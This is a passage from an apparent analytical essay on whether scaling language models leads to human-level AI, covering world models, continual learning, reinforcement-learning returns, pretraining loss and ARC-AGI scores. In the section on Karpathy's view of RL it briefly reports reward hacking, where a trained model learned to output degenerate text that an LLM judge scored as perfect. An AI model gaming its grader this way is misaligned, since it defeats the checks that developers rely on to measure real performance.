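Agents now also sometimes use symbols in the way Marcus wants. A model can write a program to multiply two long numbers, or pass its proof to software that checks every step. Marcus could fairly count this as support for hybrid systems. Advocates of scaling could answer that the models learned to use these tools through general training, without anyone building an algebra module into the network. The weak point is now the model's translation of a problem into symbols. The program will follow its rules exactly, but the model still has to recognise which rules fit an untidy situation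 and describe that situation correctly.

### World models inside language models

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus doubt that language models have a proper model of the world, but Patel told Sutton that language models contain the best world models anyone has built. Researchers can examine this directly by training a "probe", a small program that predicts a particular fact from the numbers inside a network.

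Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could still work out which squares each player held from the model's internal activations. When they changed those activations to represent a different position, the model began to predict moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using its internal board to choose moves. Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), found that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama 2, a general language model. Most of their evidence shows only that the information is present, not that the model relies on it.

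A model can also make good predictions from a badly distorted picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid turns, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that did not exist. Its performance fell sharply when they forced it to take detours. Both this model and the Othello model were small and specialised, so neither result is strong evidence about how coherent the world models in the largest systems are.

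More recently, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, compared larger language models with DINOv2, a model trained only on images. Using 1,024 pictures with matching texts, they found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured how many the two models shared. The overlap was 15.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The language model had therefore learned something from text about which scenes are alike. Earlier research had found that this overlap grows as models get larger.

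The same experiment supports LeCun's complaint about efficiency. A JEPA with only 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of texts that described the same scene, reached 18.4%. On one collection of texts, this method needed 21.6 million samples to match next-token prediction with 900 million. FutureSearch correctly objects that the overlap is not a recognised test of ability, though the measure comes from earlier work by other researchers. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that text teaches a model nothing about the physical world. The test involves no actions, so it does not show whether a language model can predict the effects of its own actions, and Balestriero and LeCun note that their theory does not cover models that predict them.

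## The case that scaling helps but key abilities are still missing

Other critics think language models are a sound foundation but doubt that more of the same training will produce human-level AI. They accept that the models reason and have learned a great deal about the world from text, but think they still can't learn as people do, from little data and with lasting results. They expect researchers to solve this eventually. But a scaling law predicts only what developers gain by doing more of what they already do, so it can't predict when researchers will invent a new method.

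### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) says he has probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. He asked models to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and help him write essays. These jobs are short and involve only text, so they ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten and kept hiring people instead.

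Patel's explanation is that models don't improve on the job as people do. Over six months, his video editors notice many small things for themselves, without anyone designing a training exercise for each one. With a model, he can only rewrite the instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone.

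Models learn within a session but lose what they learned when the session ends. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad, but they improve after he rewrites a paragraph and shows the model the result.

In June 2025 Patel guessed there was an even chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Four months later he said he had no idea whether solving this would take 5, 10 or 50 years. He expects the value of AI to jump suddenly once someone does, because copies could pool what they learned, so one model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. K2-Horizon's developers combined five separately trained copies into one model. Combining the lessons of a million copies would be much harder, especially since many of those lessons would contradict one another.

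### Amodei's answer

When Patel put this objection to him in February 2026, Amodei replied that models may not need to learn on the job, because pretraining and RL already give them far broader knowledge than any person has. He said a pretrained model contains more information about samurai, baseball and electronics than he knows, and he thinks this breadth might be enough to make models better than people at everything. Models also learn from whatever is in the context window. He said this is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and noted that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read.

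Amodei thinks these two kinds of learning may be enough for the country of geniuses. He said he was not sure, but expected them to provide a large part of it and to generate trillions of dollars in revenue. He also saw "a good chance" that researchers would solve continual learning within a year or two, or by February 2028 at the latest.

Amodei's best example is programming. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, seldom complain that the model hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as a memory. Amodei took this as support for his view that if a model can read the code and get to work, it has picked up in minutes what a new employee might need six months to learn.

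Amodei's argument works where people have written down what a newcomer needs to know. But even code often records a decision without the reason for it. Patel found that Claude Code would undo an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the automatic summary of their session left out why they had made it. Similarly, the record of a video editor's past cuts doesn't include Patel's opinion of cuts nobody tried. A model could try things and ask him, as an editor does, and the essay example suggests that it would learn from his answers. It would then have to retain those lessons for six months.

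Patel also asked why companies pay for so many RL environments, including ones that teach models to use particular programs, if models can learn as they go. He had argued in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that either models will soon learn on the job, and all this preparation is pointless, or they won't, and AGI is not imminent. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to make training broad, as web text did for GPT-2.

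The dilemma also leaves out timing. A company that expected to solve continual learning in two years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel today. People, too, take degrees before they start learning on the job. The spending is therefore good evidence that companies don't yet have a model that learns like an employee, and Amodei doesn't claim they do. It is weak evidence about whether they will have one by 2028. Patel is right that people don't rehearse every program they might use. His objection would be much stronger if a company announced that it had solved continual learning but kept buying a separate environment for each program.

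### Why models need so much data

Patel estimates that leading models train on at least 50,000 times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood. Researchers call this a difference in sample efficiency, meaning how much data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the difference reflects a deeper weakness. In November 2025, in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest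 problem they can find and generate more. He suspects this is why a model that passes very hard tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

Amodei replies that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and a person's learning, and that in-context learning falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, also compares pretraining with evolution in Patel's *AGI is still a decade away*. His example is a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth and so can't have learned to run from experience. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point that evolution reached differently.

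Patel objected that evolution can't have passed on much knowledge, because human DNA holds only about three gigabytes. Its three billion letters would fit into 750 megabytes at two bits each, which strengthens his point. The weights of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model take up about 140 gigabytes. DNA can't hold enough information to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must have supplied mainly a way of learning. Karpathy largely agreed, but answered that pretraining also does more than store facts, because the network develops internal routines for picking up new patterns from its context.

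In reply to the argument from evolution, Sutskever says people also learn quickly in fields too new for evolution to have prepared them for. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours may be relying on inherited vision. Writing software is too recent for evolution to have shaped people for it, so he infers that people have a better learning method. The inference is reasonable but not secure, since programming may make use of older abilities for language, planning and handling objects. Sutskever says he has ideas about what the better method is but can't discuss them publicly, so outsiders can't check them. He also has a financial interest in this view, because SSI has raised $3 billion to pursue its own approach.

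Counting tokens from the start of training seems like an unfair comparison. A fairer test would give a trained model and an adult the same small amount of practice at something new to both. Pretraining also happens only once, however many copies of the model a developer runs. Divided among a million copies, the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3 come to 15 million each, less than a tenth of what one person takes in.

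Poor sample efficiency therefore matters little for skills that people have written about at length, but much more where data is scarce, as in a new experimental field, one company's unwritten habits or Patel's taste in video. Buying more chips does not produce more of this data. Finding a better method may not take enormous computing power either. Sutskever points out that researchers developed the Transformer on no more than 64 of the chips available in 2017, although he agrees that building the best possible system takes far more.

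### Karpathy's missing pieces

In the same October 2025 interview, Karpathy said that nobody would yet hire an agent in place of an intern. The models weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, were bad at using computers, and couldn't remember what someone had told them. He thought these problems would take about a decade to solve, an estimate he based on intuition from some 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed or fail.

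Karpathy is also unusually critical of RL, which he calls "terrible" but better than what came before. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three of them reach the right answer. Training then reinforces every token in those three attempts, including any wrong turns, whereas a person who solved the problem would go back over the work and consider which steps had helped. When only 3% of attempts succeed, learning whether a given attempt was right provides 0.19 bits of information on average, so all 100 provide about 19 bits. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model has to write a million tokens to get those 19 bits.

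Developers could score each step instead, but this is hard to automate. Using another language model as the judge works for a while, until the model being trained learns to produce bad solutions that the judge scores highly. Karpathy describes a training run in which the scores suddenly became perfect because the judge was giving full marks to solutions that started sensibly and then broke down into "dhdhdhdh". Sutskever is more optimistic about training networks to estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. But he thinks this would mainly make RL faster, and that poor generalization would remain.

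Karpathy suspects that models also remember too much. When he was writing nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, coding agents kept trying to add a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own code. He would like to strip out most of the memorised facts and keep a "cognitive core" that reasons well and looks things up, perhaps with only a billion parameters. DeepSeek's results suggest that reasoning can be partly separated from factual knowledge. With more time, the smaller V4 model nearly matched the larger one at reasoning, but not at factual knowledge.

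He soon changed his mind about agents. In the October interview he had called their work "slop", but two months later, according to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". His misjudgment of the next two months is a reason to doubt his estimate of a decade, but what he had changed his mind about was how useful agents are to programmers. Continual learning was a separate item on his list, and agents can get better at programming and still start each job without remembering the last one.

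### Ways to make learning last

The simplest approach is to have the model write notes that it can read next time. This already works for facts and instructions, and users can read and correct the notes. It works less well for skills that are hard to put into words, as in Patel's saxophone example, and for details whose importance only becomes clear later.

A longer context window would let the model keep the full record instead of a summary. Amodei considers this an engineering problem. Patel pointed out that people find models get worse when they use very long contexts. Amodei answered that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter texts than it later lets customers use, and that the remedy is to train on longer texts. Patel wondered whether this would leave fewer training examples for the same compute.

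Memory is another obstacle. According to Patel, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. Epoch AI estimates that human thought amounts to 240,000 tokens per working day, so six months of work comes to about 30 million tokens, which would take up 9.6 terabytes for a single copy. Newer designs may store less per token, but a company that wanted a million experienced copies would still have to spend a great deal on memory.

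The remaining approach is to change the weights. Karpathy compares this to sleep. A person builds up something like a context window during the day, and the brain turns part of it into lasting memory at night. He suggests that each user could have a small set of extra weights that the model updates in this way.

The main danger is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many skills, so adjusting them to improve on this week's work can damage abilities that the work didn't use. This matters less during pretraining, because the software keeps mixing all kinds of text together. A model that learned only from one accountant's office would not keep seeing text that uses its other skills.

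Google researchers have proposed a method that also imitates sleep, according to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*. While awake, the model keeps new information in short-term memory. During sleep, it stops taking requests and transfers what it has learned into small, newly added sub-networks, leaving the old weights unchanged. It then "dreams" by training on text it has generated.

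Karpathy sees a risk in that last step, because a model's own writing looks fine one sample at a time but has too little variety. He says ChatGPT knows only about three jokes, and that a model trained for long on its own output gets much worse. Sutton goes further and calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from their algorithm.

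Companies already sell a limited form of continual learning. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory collects feedback on how an open model performs in a customer's software and uses that feedback to retrain the model automatically. One customer, Harvey, uses it to train models in contract analysis. This produces lasting improvement from real work, but it requires a data-collection system, while Patel's editors learn by paying attention.

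The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes two experiments from November 2026 that went further by having models edit weights directly, without ordinary training. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, some graded math practice problems, and up to 20 chances to test each change. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. In the other experiment, by a group at MIT, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a math test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small change probably produced such a large gain by bringing out an ability the small model already had.

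Neither experiment shows learning on the job. Fan and colleagues started every session from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, whereas an employee's experience is valuable largely because it accumulates. Nobody had independently replicated their result by late November. Patel predicted in 2025 that companies would release broken early versions of continual learning long before a full solution, and the 2026 work fits that prediction. The work doesn't refute Amodei's prediction, which still has more than a year to run.

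### Whether models can ask new questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that models trained on known answers will make discoveries, however much they know. In *The Einstein AI model*, published in March 2025, he replied to Amodei that current trends would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf had been a top student who could guess what examiners would ask, and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He thinks people wrongly imagine Einstein as a better version of a good student. Copernicus had to reject what every textbook of his time taught, which for a language model would mean rejecting its training data.

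Developers also train models with RL on mathematics or code, which rewards whatever works rather than agreement with people. A Go program trained by RL played move 37 in a 2016 game, which is often cited as a sign of machine creativity. Wolf, who anticipated this example, considers the move a brilliant answer to a question that the rules of Go had already set, and says that an Einstein-level achievement would be more like inventing Go. He also expected models to produce proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said in advance that this wouldn't change his mind. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Google DeepMind's systems solved nine of Paul Erdős's problems in 2026, but this doesn't meet Wolf's standard either, because a person had posed the problems.

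Wolf repeated his view in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), that a model predicts the most likely continuation, while great discoveries and art are interesting rather than likely. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has since given a more precise version of this argument, which The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises. Models learn by reducing errors, he argues, but Einstein had almost no errors to work from because Newton's theory matched nearly every measurement. Astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on a hidden planet. Zahavy grants that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but not that it could have come up with them.

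This seems to define errors too narrowly. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which contradicts Einstein's earlier theory of special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light. A contradiction between two theories is also an error, and a model can look for one without new measurements. It is unclear whether the model would then make the right bold assumption.

Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, says in The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* that the company wants to accelerate science, and that this does not require "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field". He is probably right that AI could be useful without doing that. But Amodei sets a higher standard, and part of his remaining doubt is whether AI can make discoveries like CRISPR. Wolf also uses CRISPR as an example of scientists seeing a new use for something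 they already knew. Amodei and Wolf agree about which kind of work is hardest for AI, but differ over how likely it is that present methods will make AI capable of it.

Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that is missing from its training data, to see whether it generates the right questions. For this test, a developer would have to train a strong model entirely on older text, and judges who already knew the answer might give the model too much credit for a vague hint.

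## Whether more computing power keeps buying better models

In late 2024, news outlets declared scaling dead because companies were reportedly gaining too little from ever-larger pretraining runs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. According to Transformer, this seemed to support the claim. Outsiders had little evidence to check it against because the companies kept their training results private, but OpenAI published some of its own in November 2026.

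### Pretraining

OpenAI reported the log-perplexity of its base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, which the scaling laws predict.

OpenAI used code from its internal codebase as the test text because the model's developers knew it was not on the internet. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes, quotes them explaining that a model that memorises better will seem smarter if the test resembles the training text.

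日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026) lists the values from OpenAI's chart. The last column below converts most of them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37.3% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40.1% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
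| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 0.893 | 40.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 41.1% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 42.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 43.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 45.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | 48.1% |

Pretraining loss fell by 0.025 in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then by 0.127 in the next eleven months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of released models. The lines show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

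So pretraining has not stopped working. The figures are much weaker evidence about returns on computing power, because OpenAI plotted them against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

Outsiders generally estimate that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, and its loss was 0.037 lower. At that rate, getting from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra through compute alone would have taken roughly 1,300 times GPT-4.5's compute. The two models were 21 months apart, and no company's computing power grew nearly that fast. So unless something is wrong with the measurement, most of the drop in loss in 2026 must have come from better methods and data.

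gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation than a sudden acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep part of the curve is a backlog clearing. The long-run average fits that quite well. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra the loss fell by 0.041 a year, close to what ten times the compute seems to have bought for GPT-4.5, and Aschenbrenner had estimated that "effective compute", which includes better algorithms, was growing about tenfold a year. The match is loose, since GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of better methods. But it is a reason not to extend the 2026 slope far into the future.

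There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Packing more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text.

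I worry more that the choice of code limits what the result means than that it introduces error. A model trained on more code will predict code better, but it may not have improved at law or biology.

Anthropic's results offer some reassurance. In December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. The two curves can't be compared point by point. Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

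### Reinforcement learning

Loss does not reflect the effect of RL. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also barely differed in loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

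These gains came from RL together with the longer reasoning that it made useful. OpenAI's September 2024 charts for o1 show the two separately. One plots accuracy on a mathematics contest against RL compute, and the other against the compute the model used while answering. In both, each tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by roughly the same amount, a relationship researchers call log-linear.

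In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared how accuracy rises with more RL compute and with more compute while answering. A hundred times more RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, whereas a hundred times more compute while answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. RL therefore needed roughly twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Ord also estimated that reasoning about 1,000 times longer improves a model as much as one step between GPT generations, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. With twice as many tenfold increases, the same step would take about a million times more RL compute, compared with about a hundred times more pretraining compute.

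The figure of a million is weakly supported because it relies on one model's results in one contest and on a rough conversion between kinds of compute. His point about cost is better supported. RL was cheap to scale at first because developers had spent so little on it, but further tenfold increases become expensive once it costs as much as pretraining. Epoch AI illustrates GPT-4.5's costs with $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for the training after it. Scaling up that later training tenfold would raise the total by 9%, a hundredfold would roughly double it, and a thousandfold would bring it to $2.2 billion, about eleven times the original total.

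Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tested whether the straight lines continue in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. The share of unseen problems that their models solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute, R₀ the success rate before RL, and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model makes 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid, and 99% at a hundred times. The tenfold increases just before and after C_mid each add 41 percentage points, while the next adds eight. A chart covering only the first two increases would show a straight line, so a log-linear chart may show only the middle of an S-curve.

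However, the ceiling can change. Many changes to the training recipe affected only how fast a run approached its ceiling, but more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger base model also had a higher ceiling, and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. If this holds for the largest systems, RL should have a higher ceiling with the better base models of 2026.

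### Longer reasoning

A developer pays to train a model once, but reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. If an answer with a 20% chance of being right costs 10 cents, the slope Ord read from OpenAI's chart implies that one with an 80% chance costs $10. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore give only one of the more accurate answers for every 100 of the less accurate ones.

In a related essay from 2025, Ord argued that most of the recent gains from RL depended on this longer reasoning. If so, each advance makes models more expensive to use. Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that the added expense does not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. A year earlier, it had estimated that the price of matching a fixed score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. At the slowest rate, the $10 answer would cost $1.11 after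 a year and 12 cents after two.

Epoch AI seems to be right about any fixed task, though some of the fall in price may reflect cheap models that developers tuned for popular tests. Ord's argument applies to the tasks that the newest model can barely do, and those tasks keep changing. Amodei's geniuses would start out as the newest model, so they might run in small numbers at first and reach the millions a year or two later.

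### How progress can be smooth and returns still diminish

Suppose an RL run costing $1 million brings a model to 33% on a test, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 16.5 points, as on OpenAI's chart. Suppose also that the price of compute stays the same. If a company spends five times as much on the run each year, the model's score rises by 11.5 points a year (16.5 × log₁₀ 5).

| Year | Cost of the run | Score | Extra cost per point gained |
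|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | 33% | |
| 1 | $5 million | 44.5% | $0.35 million |
| 2 | $25 million | 56% | $1.7 million |
| 3 | $125 million | 67.6% | $8.7 million |

The scores form a straight line when plotted against time, so it is fair to call the progress smooth and predictable. But each point also costs five times as much as it did the year before, so returns are diminishing steeply. Amodei usually emphasizes the steady progress, and Ord the rising cost.

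Test scores alone don't show whether spending on more computing power is worthwhile, because a model's value doesn't rise in proportion to its score. Raising a model's reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step adds less than one point, but it could make the model reliable enough to sell for long tasks. A larger gain can be worth little if it comes from problems that no customer has.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

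A single test distinguishes less well between models as their scores approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by estimating the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the trend since 2024 are 14 to 15 points a year. It also found that models that do not reason before answering gained only 6 points a year. This fits the perplexity figures, in which pretraining contributed little between 2023 and 2025.

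The index stayed close to its trend in 2026 even though OpenAI's loss fell seven times faster. Lower loss may take time to turn into skill, or the loss on OpenAI's code may overstate the change. Results from Anthropic look more like an acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company's models were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years. On METR's chart of Anthropic's version of the index, the recent trend is 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found a good fit with a one-off jump at the Claude Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. With so few models, it is hard to tell these patterns apart.

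The training pauses of 2026 slightly distort all these trends. OpenAI stopped some of its RL for two weeks in August, paused the training of its latest models in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Delays make progress look slower, and skipping a release makes the next one look like a bigger jump.

Small differences on the index mean little. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3) and o3 (145.3 to 148.5) overlap. The size of a point is also a matter of convention. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. An acceleration in both the index and METR's time horizons may come from a flaw that the two measures share, according to the same essay. Nobody has established which score would correspond to human-level AI, and a model could keep gaining points without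 learning on the job if the tests don't require it.

### How long the inputs can grow

Companies have made some advances without the very largest training runs, which had probably passed 10^26 operations by 2025. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, and many took far fewer. Companies still have room to train larger models if they can find the text, chips, power and money.

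Pretraining will probably run out of new text before it reaches any other limit. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By the Chinchilla rule, training data should grow with the square root of compute. A company that now trains on 30 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion after increasing its compute a hundredfold, which takes less than three years if compute grows fivefold a year. It could then repeat text, generate it with models, or use more images and video, but the old scaling laws don't show that these would work as well as new text.

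Chip sales are still growing fast. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Fortune, and its total revenue had more than doubled in a year. Electricity supply is harder to expand. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If its computing power grew fivefold a year while chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, the site would need 3.4 gigawatts after one year, 12 after two and 43 after three, which is nearly a tenth of average electricity use in the United States. Companies can spread training over several sites, but they would still need enough electricity to run them all.

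The spending has a similar problem. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Three more years of growth at that rate would bring annual spending to $4 trillion, more than a tenth of the present American economy. Investors might fund that if AI revenue kept up, but they would need to see very large returns well before then.

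Even if spending grew 77% a year and each dollar bought 40% more computing power every year, the computing power that companies buy would grow about 2.5-fold a year, half the recent fivefold rate. In the worked example, the model would then gain 6.6 points a year instead of 11.5, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

### How much better algorithms contribute

Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a twofold to sixfold yearly saving in compute, which could compound to anywhere from 8-fold to 216-fold over three years. A single advance can save more than this yearly range. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let OpenAI match GPT-4.5's overall performance at about a tenth of the training cost, not counting the experiments needed to develop those techniques.

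Researchers have trouble separating the effects of better algorithms from those of scale because some improvements only help in large models. An influential estimate held that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years on small models and could explain less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding estimates for the innovations they had not tested. When they accounted for larger scales, they could explain an almost 7,000-fold gain. Most of it came from the switch to the Transformer, whose advantage over the older design grew with compute.

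Better algorithms may not make up for slower growth in computing power. Some of the measured gains from algorithms would not have appeared without larger models, and researchers need chips to find out which ideas work at scale. A company short of chips would probably find fewer improvements and get less from the ones it found.

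## Whether test scores and new proofs show general intelligence

Rising test scores support Amodei's forecast only if they reflect an ability that carries over to new kinds of work. A model can also score higher because it was trained on similar questions, and we can't tell which happened from the score alone. In 2019 François Chollet, a software engineer who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed a way of measuring intelligence that takes such training into account.

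### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula averages the following over many tasks:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

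Priors are the information a system starts with, experience is what it practises on, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from the practice. Suppose two programs start with almost no priors and learn to play a new game equally well, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. The first would rate 100 times as high. Nobody calculates the formula for real systems, because it measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can find.

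Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are a practical substitute. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The puzzles require only basic notions such as counting, symmetry and objects. Each puzzle has its own rule, so in principle memorising old puzzles is little help.

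For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. In July 2026 the foundation verified a score of 92.5%.

Some of that improvement probably came from practice. The test puzzles are hidden, but companies can generate huge numbers of similar ones and train on them. In its review of the 2025 results, the foundation noted that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's usual number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently seen such puzzles in training. That training makes the "experience" in Chollet's formula much larger than a person's, even if the model never saw the hidden puzzles.

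ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on both success and how few actions the player needs. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored 0.5% when the foundation released them in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that kept the model's reasoning between requests.

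The standard harness treats every company's model the same way, while the other uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context window. The 37-point difference came from what the model could look back on. For example, a player who works out on move 12 that a blue tile opens a door, but no longer has that reasoning on move 13, has to work it out again or waste moves.

The ARC Prize Foundation uses the lower figure to compare companies, which seems right for a ranking. The higher figure is arguably a better guide to what the whole system can do, because people also remember their reasoning. Neither figure accounts for pretraining. A model that needs few actions in a new game may have needed trillions of training tokens to become that efficient.

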